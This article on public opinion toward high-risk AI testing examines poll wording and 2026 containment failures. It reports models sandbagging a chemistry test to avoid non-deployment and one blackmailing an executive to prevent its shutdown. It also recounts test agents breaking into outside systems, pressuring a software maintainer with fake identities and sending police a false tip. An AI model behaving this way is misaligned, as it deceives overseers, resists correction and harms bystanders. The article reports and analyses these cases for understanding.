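# Public acceptance of controlled high-risk testing of advanced AI systems

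## What high-risk AI testing is and what accepting it means

High-risk testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately provoking or enabling dangerous behaviour in an AI system, in a test that could itself cause harm if its controls fail. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests, as do specialist security firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce language and computer code. Many now work as agents, with tools to run programs, send email or use the internet, so a dangerous output can be an action as well as text.

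Developers run these tests to find harmful abilities before release, when they can still retrain the model, add filters, limit access or hold the model back. Once the model is public, the first person to find such an ability may be someone who wants to use it. The large companies have also made commitments that would be hard to keep without these tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several. For example, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats, and Google has committed to tracking whether its models assist with high-impact cyberattacks.

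The weak point in this reasoning is that a test can miss what the testers are looking for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an experiment in which a model taking a chemistry test learned from a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and decided to get some of the answers wrong. When UK AISI tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research work and found none, it cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. One remedy, which CSIS recommends, is to make the tests more realistic, with working tools and longer tasks. But realism is also much of what makes a test dangerous, so anyone judging such a test has to weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm that tends to increase with it.

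### Four kinds of test

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses before others do. CSIS recounts a well-known case in which Anthropic's researchers placed a model in a simulated company. The model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The executive was fictional, so the test endangered nobody. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in curbing the behaviour in those scenarios, which is how proponents expect testing to help.

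Adversarial tests are riskier when they run in real environments. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its owner's email system while protecting a secret for someone else. In a case like this, the person at risk is whoever gave the agent access to their accounts. Testers can also harm members of the public who have no connection to the test by publishing their methods, since a method that gets past one model's safeguards may work on models already in use.

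A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a weapon. Testers often remove the safeguards first. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others, so a low score with these safeguards on may show only that they worked. OpenAI (2026) says it lowers safeguards in some tests for this reason, to measure the underlying capability. In July 2026, for instance, UK AISI instructed agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. The classifiers were disabled, and the agents had a live internet connection so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would.

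Containment protects everyone else from a model in this condition. It consists of technical barriers meant to keep a tested system from affecting anything outside the test. The usual barrier is a sandbox, which Gold's July 2026 CNN report, *What went wrong*, describes as a confined environment that isolates its contents from the rest of the world. (CSIS uses "containment" more broadly, to include measures such as human approval of important actions.) Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes two ways containment can fail. In an escape, the model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, while in a misconfiguration, it uses a gap that people left by setting the sandbox up wrongly. UK AISI's live connection was neither, because the testers opened it deliberately and relied on the agents to attack only the simulated networks.

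If containment fails, a test can harm bystanders, meaning people or organisations that never agreed to take part, such as the owner of a website or the customers whose data a company holds. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts how models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Gold contrasts AI testing with biology, where researchers who handle dangerous viruses work under strict rules against leaks. No such rules covered the escape of AI agents at the time.

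Sometimes researchers deliberately train a model to have a bad trait, such as deceiving its users, so that they can study how the trait arises and whether their methods detect or remove it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal for such work at Anthropic, argues that a model that deceives well will escape notice, so research has to begin with models that are known to be deceptive because someone trained them to be. (Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended.) In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, trained them further not to admit it, and released them for other researchers to use.

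The obvious danger is that a faulty model ends up in use. Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI investigator that identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools they tried. A copy that had lost its label might well pass an inspection and harm the people who relied on it. The damage would depend on the trait, and with these models it would probably be modest, since the behaviours include flattery and self-promotion. One commenter on *Three types of model organism*, an online post about this research, compared training a model to have a dangerous capability, to see whether it can be done, with gain-of-function research. In that research, biologists give an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes making a pathogen more dangerous.

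The fourth kind of test has human participants, who attempt harmful tasks, or harmless stand-ins for them, with an AI system's help. Researchers call these uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for them on the ground that red-teaming usually stops once a model has produced harmful text, which leaves open whether anybody could do anything with it. Their proposed measure is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

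where the people without AI may still use ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means that the AI adds nothing. Among the earlier studies they collected, those that report a ratio all concern biological threats, and the values run from 0.94 to 2.5.

The most ambitious example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of them were given AI models without safety classifiers. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type that causes no known human disease. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Tests of knowledge have had different results. In *LLM Novice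 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biosecurity problems that they worked through on a computer.

Participants in an uplift study can be harmed, for example in a laboratory accident. Hong and colleagues took the precautions usual in medical research: safety training, written consent, approval by an ethics board and freedom to leave without penalty. The study can also put outsiders at risk, because if the AI helps a great deal, the study will have taught a group of strangers a dangerous skill. Nobody knows in advance whether this will happen. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. That forecast was too high, but a forecast for another study could be too low. Harmless stand-ins reduce the danger, but, as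 Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, success at a stand-in does not always predict success at the real task.

These tests vary widely in how dangerous they are. A blackmail scenario with invented characters can hardly hurt anyone, but a model with its safeguards off and internet access can. The term "high-risk test" properly applies only to the second kind, where a containment failure would affect real people. Most of what the public hears described as "AI safety testing" is less dangerous.

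### Three questions about testing

Surveys on the subject tend to run together three questions that a person could answer in quite different ways.

One question is whether companies should test AI before they release it. Americans overwhelmingly support this, or at least the rules that go with it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of 1,690 adults in June 2026, 89% supported making companies publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems. The poll question presents testing as a precaution and gives respondents no reason to think a test could hurt anybody.

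Supporting AI testing in general is different from accepting a test that is itself dangerous. Such a test could harm people, so someone who wants every model tested can still object to a particular test, the company running it, or the level of protection for outsiders. General support for testing is therefore little evidence that a person would accept a dangerous test. It could even be misleading, since people who favour testing because AI frightens them may be especially likely to object to switching off a model's safeguards.

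The remaining question is how much risk is tolerable once the precautions are in place. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. That expectation applies to AI that people live with, whereas a test is a single event meant to make later AI safer. The aviation figure doesn't show whether people would hold a test to a looser standard for that reason, or to a stricter one because someone creates the danger deliberately.

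### Acceptance, support, trust and willingness

Acceptance here means judging that an activity may go ahead. It is weaker than support, which means wanting the activity to happen. Many people, for example, accept a neighbour's building work without enthusiasm.

The difference between supporting a project and accepting it can change the result of a survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes an experiment on support for a hypothetical technology-company project involving an AI system with supposed subjective experience, meaning feelings or perceptions of its own. Among the 250 members of the public in the comparison group, 41.6% supported the project, 34.0% opposed it, 14.4% chose "neither support nor oppose" and 10.0% did not know. The scale measures support, but it doesn't show how many people in the "neither" group would let the project proceed. Acceptance would be 56%,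 a majority, if all of them would, but only 41.6% if none would.

Trust is the belief that the people in charge are competent and honest about what they find. It can be low even where support for testing is high. When Gallup asked Americans who should carry out safety tests, 72% chose independent experts and 37% chose the companies themselves. Those answers are consistent with a public that wants the tests done but doubts the developers, although Gallup did not measure trust directly. The distinction between trust and support matters a good deal for a high-risk test, because outsiders can rarely inspect the containment and have to rely on what others tell them about it.

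Willingness to take part in a study also differs from public approval of it. The 153 people in the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues volunteered for hourly pay, but their choice does not show whether other residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the laboratory is, would have approved of the study. People can also approve of research that they would never join.

### What direct evidence exists

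No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have described a dangerous AI test, with its risks and benefits, to a representative sample of the public and asked whether the test should go ahead. Such a question could have been overlooked in a long questionnaire.

Gallup and similar pollsters have asked only about AI testing in general. The closest poll is from YouGov, which found after the incidents of 2026 that 61% of Britons supported stricter government regulation of AI testing practices. YouGov did not ask whether these people would accept testing under stricter rules or hoped the rules would end it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked how far testing can prevent AI systems from harming people, but not about the dangers of testing. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* has nearly the right design, since it compared support for a project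 with and without safeguards, but the project was not a dangerous test.

For now, conclusions about public acceptance of high-risk AI tests have to rest on indirect evidence from polls on related questions and research on other activities in which people create a danger in order to learn from it. The closest well-studied comparison is the human challenge trial, a medical study in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers under controlled conditions, for instance to find out whether a vaccine works. The main risk in these trials falls on people who have given informed consent, meaning that they understand the risks and agree freely, whereas an AI model that escapes from a test mostly endangers bystanders who were never asked.

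## Polls on whether AI should be tested, and what their questions measure

Pollsters have often asked whether somebody should check AI systems for safety, and large majorities have said yes. In an early survey, Deltapoll questioned about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries in October 2023. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the survey ahead of the AI safety summit that the UK hosted that autumn. *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for having a government-backed institute evaluate AI ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, and was 62% in the UK.

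The main polls since then are American. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked who should carry out safety tests (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In May 2026, Morning Consult polled only Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). In June, the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found the 89% support for publishing safety-test results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came in late September, after models under test had broken into outside systems.

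| Poll | Date and sample | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 US adults | Support or oppose requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 US adults | Support or oppose requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
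| Verasight | Same survey | Support or oppose federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% support, 19% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely US voters | Choose between required and voluntary government review before release | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May 2026; 750 Republican voters | Choose between independent testing required by law, voluntary testing by companies, and no testing standards | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
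| Vigers and Lall | 2025; US adults | Say who should conduct safety tests | 72% independent experts, 48% government, 37% each company |

The percentages are not a ranking, because the samples and questions differ. Gallup's 72%, for instance, is the share who want independent experts to do the testing, not the share who want testing. People could evidently choose more than one tester, since the three figures add up to more than 100%.

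### How the format shapes the answer

The simplest kind of question asks whether people agree with a statement. Deltapoll used this format for its item on independent experts. The AI Policy Institute used it for three statements about controlling AI, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. But some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, either to be polite or to finish the questionnaire quickly. Asking people to support or oppose a single proposal, as Quinnipiac and Verasight did, has a similar weakness, because respondents see no alternatives they might prefer.

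A forced choice makes people pick between alternatives, so they can't answer by habitually saying yes. The Americans for Responsible Innovation poll of Republican voters shows how much this can matter, because it included both a support question and a forced choice on nearly the same proposal. About 85% said they would support requiring independent audits of advanced AI companies. When the same people had to choose between independent testing required by law, voluntary testing and no testing standards, 71% chose the legal requirement. So at least 13% of the sample supported compulsory audits but preferred an approach without compulsory tests. Audits and security tests differ somewhat, which may explain some of the gap, but it looks as if a fair number of people would go along with a requirement they don't much care about.

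The result of a forced-choice question depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, which 8% chose. Required government review had a smaller lead over voluntary review, 65% to 22%. The effect was clearest in two questions about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers for AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports in its online summary that 57% chose a local ban on new centres when the alternative was centres with no rules on AI, compared with 38% when the alternative was centres with safeguards.

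The most demanding questions give arguments for both sides before asking for an opinion. The AI Policy Institute wrote several of these, including one about a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. The institute told respondents that supporters say the bill would prevent large-scale harm, while opponents say it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. In response, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. Support was 65% for a formal government review process and 59% for testing by government experts.

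In that survey, support ran from 82% to 86% for the agree-or-disagree statements, from 62% to 78% for the forced choices about federal oversight, and from 59% to 71% for the three oversight questions with arguments attached. The harder formats probably explain part of the decline, but the figures can't show how much because the subjects changed too, and an off switch is easier to like than a federal review process.

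The AI Policy Institute says that it presented regulation with the counterargument attached, and that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. The full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that some questions did this and others did not. In the question that produced the 78% figure, respondents read that mandatory standards would address extreme risks, such as the use of AI to create biological weapons, but read nothing about what the standards might cost.

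### One question in full

The question about government experts comes closer than the others to describing a dangerous-capability evaluation. Respondents first read that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release. The tests would focus on national security, particularly whether the models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks or other dangerous uses.

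They then read that supporters say this would help the government catch serious risks before powerful AI is widely available, and that critics say it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI development. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether they supported or opposed "government safety testing on AI models", 59% supported it, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

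This is a decent question by the standards of opinion polling. It identifies the testers and the purpose, includes the critics' view, and lets people say that they are not sure. Respondents did not learn that such tests often run with a model's safeguards off, that containment can fail, or who would compensate bystanders if it did. The question presents critics as objecting that testing burdens business, but doesn't mention the objection that it might hurt somebody.

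This question gave respondents no particular reason to think about a test going wrong. A few of the 23% who said no may have thought of it anyway and answered no for that reason, but the poll cannot separate them from people who dislike government interference. It would have been a question about a high-risk test if the critics' side had included one more sentence saying that a model might get out during the test and attack real systems.

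This question got the lowest support of the eight that the institute asked about federal oversight, and the reason may be that it had the government do the testing. Among Democrats, 56% supported tests by government experts, while 72% supported the bill requiring companies to test. Among Republicans, the figures were 65% and 72%. With Donald Trump as president, Democrats had more reason than Republicans to hesitate over federal testing, which could explain why the gap was larger among Democrats. The two questions differ in other ways too, so this is a guess, but it fits the party figures better than the idea that the mention of weapons made people afraid of the test.

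### Why support for testing is not acceptance of dangerous tests

Like Verasight's question on publishing test results, the other questions treat testing as a precaution and mention no risk from the test itself. The wording often includes the protective purpose: experts test AI "to ensure it is safe", the standards are safety standards, or the review comes before the public can use the system. Few people are likely to object to testing described this way.

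Several of the questions also cover only what should happen after the dangerous testing is done. Verasight asked about blocking the release of a system "found to pose a risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and 81% of its Republican respondents said yes. Neither question measured opinion on how to obtain such findings.

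Two of the polls present slower AI development as a drawback of safety measures, but for most of the public it is closer to a benefit. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards even if they slow AI development. Vigers and Lall report that 80% in the Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while only 9% put speed first. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. A failed test would harm people who may have gained nothing from it, and support for slowing the AI industry doesn't show whether the public would accept that harm.

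Much of the support for testing may also come from distrust of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. People who distrust the companies could support outside checks but oppose testing a dangerous model in a sandbox that the companies built themselves.

It is hard to infer views on high-risk testing from Quinnipiac's question about the pace of AI development. Given four options, 30% of respondents thought that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% favoured slowing down. Respondents in the 30% might welcome a high-risk test as a way to evaluate safety, or they might be appalled by it because someone would have to build the powerful system first and then try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

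The public might still accept high-risk tests. People who want serious testing might well accept, on reflection, the danger that comes with making it realistic. The 59% who supported tests by government experts did so after reading that the tests would deal with biological weapons and nuclear attacks, but their answers don't show whether they would accept or reject tests that are themselves high-risk.

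### Opinions formed on the spot

Most people have not thought much about how companies should test AI. When an interviewer asks, they base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a news story, a film or the wording of the question. Even a sincere answer may be different a month later.

One way to look for this is to ask people the same questions twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for attitudes to new data centres nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier answers predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't predict them. Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so on the expected impact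 of AI, the first answers account for about 41% of the variation in the second.

Some of this variation must be noise, but the correlation was also only 0.66 when the researchers asked a factual question, how often people had used AI in the past month. Answers to that question can differ because habits change, memories are imprecise and answer scales are crude. Opinions about AI's impact were about as stable as these reports of use, so their instability is not good evidence that people were answering at random. Some opinions also changed in earnest. Opposition to local data centres, for example, rose from 49% to 61% in those four months.

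Overall poll results can stay steady even when individuals change their answers. In the Annenberg survey, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives some reason to trust polls on what the public as a whole thinks about regulation, but less reason to trust them on high-risk testing, which the survey did not ask about and which is far less familiar than regulation or data centres.

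Opinion looks much firmer when a poll has no "I don't know" option. Verasight's questions about outside review and blocking releases allowed only four answers: strongly support, support, oppose and strongly oppose. Other questions in the same survey let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough to answer, and many did. Thirty-five percent were not sure who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 33% were not sure about the motives behind the companies' own proposals for regulation or lacked the information to answer. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

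That last question concerned a particular dispute, so its figure is probably too high to apply to testing in general. Suppose instead that a third of respondents would have declined to judge outside review, with supporters and opponents dropping out at the same rate. Support would then have been about 60% instead of 89%, but supporters would still have outnumbered opponents eight to one. Omitting a "don't know" option therefore mainly exaggerates how many people hold a view, and the poll may still show correctly which side is larger.

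Leaving out a "no opinion" option can also make an answer impossible to interpret. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, which is reasonable, since the list had no other option for people without one. It could equally mean that respondents trusted nobody on the list. The difference matters for a high-risk test, because people without an opinion may be open to persuasion, while people who trust no operator probably aren't.

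### Samples and sponsors

The polls also differ in how they find people. The Quinnipiac University Poll dials random telephone numbers, so in principle anyone with a telephone could be in the sample. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Verasight recruits some of its panel by randomly selecting addresses or telephone numbers and some through online targeting.

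Pollsters who use opt-in panels adjust the results so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, education and past vote. This adjustment cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, people who take online surveys for rewards may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education. The margin of error published with such polls, 4.2 percentage points in the AI Policy Institute's case, accounts for random variation in who is sampled but not for this kind of bias.

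To address the worry, the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions, and it reports that the results were close. This is useful evidence about the panel but not about the wording, because YouGov asked the questions exactly as the institute had written them.

A sponsor with a position influences a poll most through the wording of its questions. Rocco, announcing a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, mentioned that the group had written to the White House earlier that week to recommend mandatory testing. Some of the poll's questions favor that position. One asked respondents to choose between two officials' remarks, one that the private sector should be allowed to "cook" and the other that the government would make sure things stay safe. Respondents chose the second by 71% to 12%.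 Another asked how the government should approach "risky AI systems" and offered a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither. Only 9% chose neither, but there was no option for lighter oversight.

Two polls give some idea of how much such wording can affect answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republican voters that President Trump was considering a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. A month later, the AI Policy Institute described much the same testing to its own sample, without Trump's name and with the critics' arguments, and 65% of the Republicans supported it. The 12-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but some of it may come from differences between the panels or from events between the two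 polls.

Verasight has cleaner evidence that a politician's name affects support, though for a proposal unrelated to testing. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), it randomly assigned respondents to one of two wordings of a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the plan came from an unnamed senator and 64% when it came from Bernie Sanders.

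Sponsors also choose what to ask about, which may matter more than the wording. A group that wants mandatory testing gains little by asking whether tests are dangerous, and one that opposes regulation is more likely to ask about red tape. This may partly explain why all these polls omit the danger of the tests, although few pollsters would have thought to ask about it before 2026.

### The case against AI surveys, and a reply

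Some researchers think surveys are a poor way to learn what the public wants from AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) presents this view most fully. It reviews 44 academic papers that used public surveys about AI and reports a small survey that the team ran in six countries.

Their review found much careless work. Of the 44 papers, 14 claimed a representative sample but used the word so inconsistently that Tahaei and colleagues call the result an illusion of representation. Ten did not report where they found their participants, and 15 did not disclose who paid for the research. Thirty-eight did not report testing their questions on anyone beforehand, so the researchers had little way of knowing whether people understood the questions as intended. Only one paper reported several rounds of the same survey. In the six-country survey, the team discarded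 12 of 300 responses because they appeared to come from an AI system or the internet.

The deeper objection is that surveys give the public little influence. Tahaei and colleagues place them low on a well-known scale of public participation, at the level of consultation, where officials or companies ask people for their views and then use or ignore them as they like. Respondents have no say in which questions are worth asking and seldom hear what came of their answers. Tahaei and colleagues also worry about surveys that carry Western assumptions into other countries. This concern has some force for high-risk testing, since a model that escapes onto the internet could do damage anywhere, and the nine countries in the Deltapoll survey were all rich.

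Tahaei and colleagues reviewed academic papers and left organisations such as Gallup for later work, so their findings may not all apply to the polls on AI testing. The 2026 polls were rather more open than the papers. Verasight, the AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation all published their questions and the full distribution of answers, whereas only 9 of the 44 papers included materials such as the questionnaire. The polls may be no better than the papers at trying out questions in advance. The AI Policy Institute, for example, mentions only an internal review. The point about consultation still applies, because a majority in even a well-run poll is not permission from the people whom a test might harm.

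The best reply to the critics is that polls with different methods and sponsors produce similar results. Random telephone polls and web panels both find that close to nine in ten respondents support outside checks on AI. Polls from sponsors with no obvious stake in AI policy get results in line with those from advocacy groups. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported for Fox News in May that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 8 in 10 adults in the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Support also differs little by party, with Verasight finding 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans in favour of independent review.

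Each of the problems described above affects only some of these polls. A habit of agreeing cannot explain the results of the forced-choice questions, and the lack of a "don't know" option cannot explain those of the AI Policy Institute, which offered one and still found majorities for every kind of testing it asked about. Biased panels cannot explain Quinnipiac's figures. The critics' doubts are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they do little to undermine the finding that most Americans want somebody independent to test AI, because unrelated errors are unlikely to have all produced the same majority.

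Agreement between polls can only rule out mistakes that the polls do not share. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives a small example of a missing question from the Quinnipiac survey. 81% of respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the pollsters did not ask them to rank safety against competition with China, so we don't know which they would put first. Similarly, no poll on AI testing has asked about the danger of the tests themselves, and repeating the existing questions with better samples would not fill that gap.

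## Opinion after AI tests went wrong in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the public had little reason to think that testing an AI system could hurt anyone. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed a series of tests in which AI agents had acted against real organisations and people. Polls from those months are the obvious place to look for any change in public acceptance of such tests. Pollsters asked about blame, regulation and the pace of AI development, but none appears to have asked whether the tests should continue.

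### The failures and their disclosure

In the first case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported an AI-powered break-in on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards off, and broke in to get the answers.

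OpenAI later found that the models that compromised Hugging Face had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. The Indian Express reports that some of OpenAI's internal data was exposed on the public internet, and that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised.

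OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

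The more serious limits were on what the researchers could examine. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI restricted the investigation to the single week of the Hugging Face attack and let the researchers read the agents' logs only in its offices. The company shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so the team used AI models to review them, and Wijk found that these models accepted what the agents had written too readily. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months in less depth. For most of that period, then, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how badly containment failed.

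OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs showed its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the first in April. In one case Claude accessed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces all four to tests that the same outside contractor had built.

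A test by the UK government's AISI also went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking test in late July. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer of public software to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. On the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, in one of which a model broke into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

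AISI also admitted that it had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access to be acceptable with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The people the agents later approached had no part in that judgement.

In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that a Claude model, told to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. In a separate test, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. The tip went to spam and no investigator saw it, but the police were still angry, mainly about how long they had waited to hear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the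 model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it from Anthropic nine days after that, on 7 October.

| Test | Outsiders affected | When it happened | When they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking test | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | July | Hugging Face detected the break-in itself; OpenAI named its models on 21 July and was still notifying other services a week later |
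| Anthropic's hacking tests (first three cases) | Three organisations | From April | Anthropic sent notice on 27 July, but by 30 July had not reached one of them |
| UK AISI's hacking test | People who maintain or use software on the GitHub platform | 25–28 July | Shortly before AISI published its report in early August |
| Anthropic's test on random webpages | Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October |

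The known damage is break-ins, stolen data, attempted deception and cleanup work. This is modest compared with what people fear from AI, although some of the organisations remain anonymous and their losses are hard to judge from outside. The delays are harder to excuse, since an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or warn its customers.

### Blame and regulation in Britain

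After the first reports of these failures, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility for them. More than half (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14% did not know. Between 55% and 58% of each age group blamed the company that built the AI. Among people over 65, 21% blamed the researchers or engineers, compared with 10% to 14% in the younger groups.

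YouGov also asked what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Legal liability for companies whose AI causes damage had the most support, at 64%, followed by stricter government regulation of AI testing practices at 61%. Independent audits before deployment had 42% support, and industry self-regulation with voluntary codes had 24%. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the figures add up to 191%.

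YouGov's summary omits the sample size, the survey dates and the full wording of the questions. The sample size probably matters little for the main results. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 56% and 14%, though liability and regulation could well be tied. The wording matters more, because a question about AI systems that gained "unauthorised access" to other people's computers invites blame. Respondents might have been more forgiving if asked about a safety test that uncovered a dangerous ability before release, which is how OpenAI and AISI would presumably describe the same events.

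YouGov did not ask whether the tests should stop, and none of the four measures would end them. Liability determines who pays after an accident, so it is compatible with allowing the test. An audit before deployment would probably mean more testing, because auditors have to examine the model.

The 42% for audits is lower than the 76% of Britons who agreed in a 2023 Deltapoll survey that independent experts should test powerful AI. The difference in format could explain the whole gap, since people given a list may select only the items they care about most. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the failures put people off testing.

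The blame question also fits some of the cases badly, because it refers to the company that "built and deployed" the system. AISI, a government body, ran its own test on models that Anthropic and OpenAI had built, and a contractor built the tests in which Claude entered other organisations' systems. YouGov's published answers include no separate option for whoever designed or ran the test, although that is arguably the first party to consider blaming when a high-risk test goes wrong.

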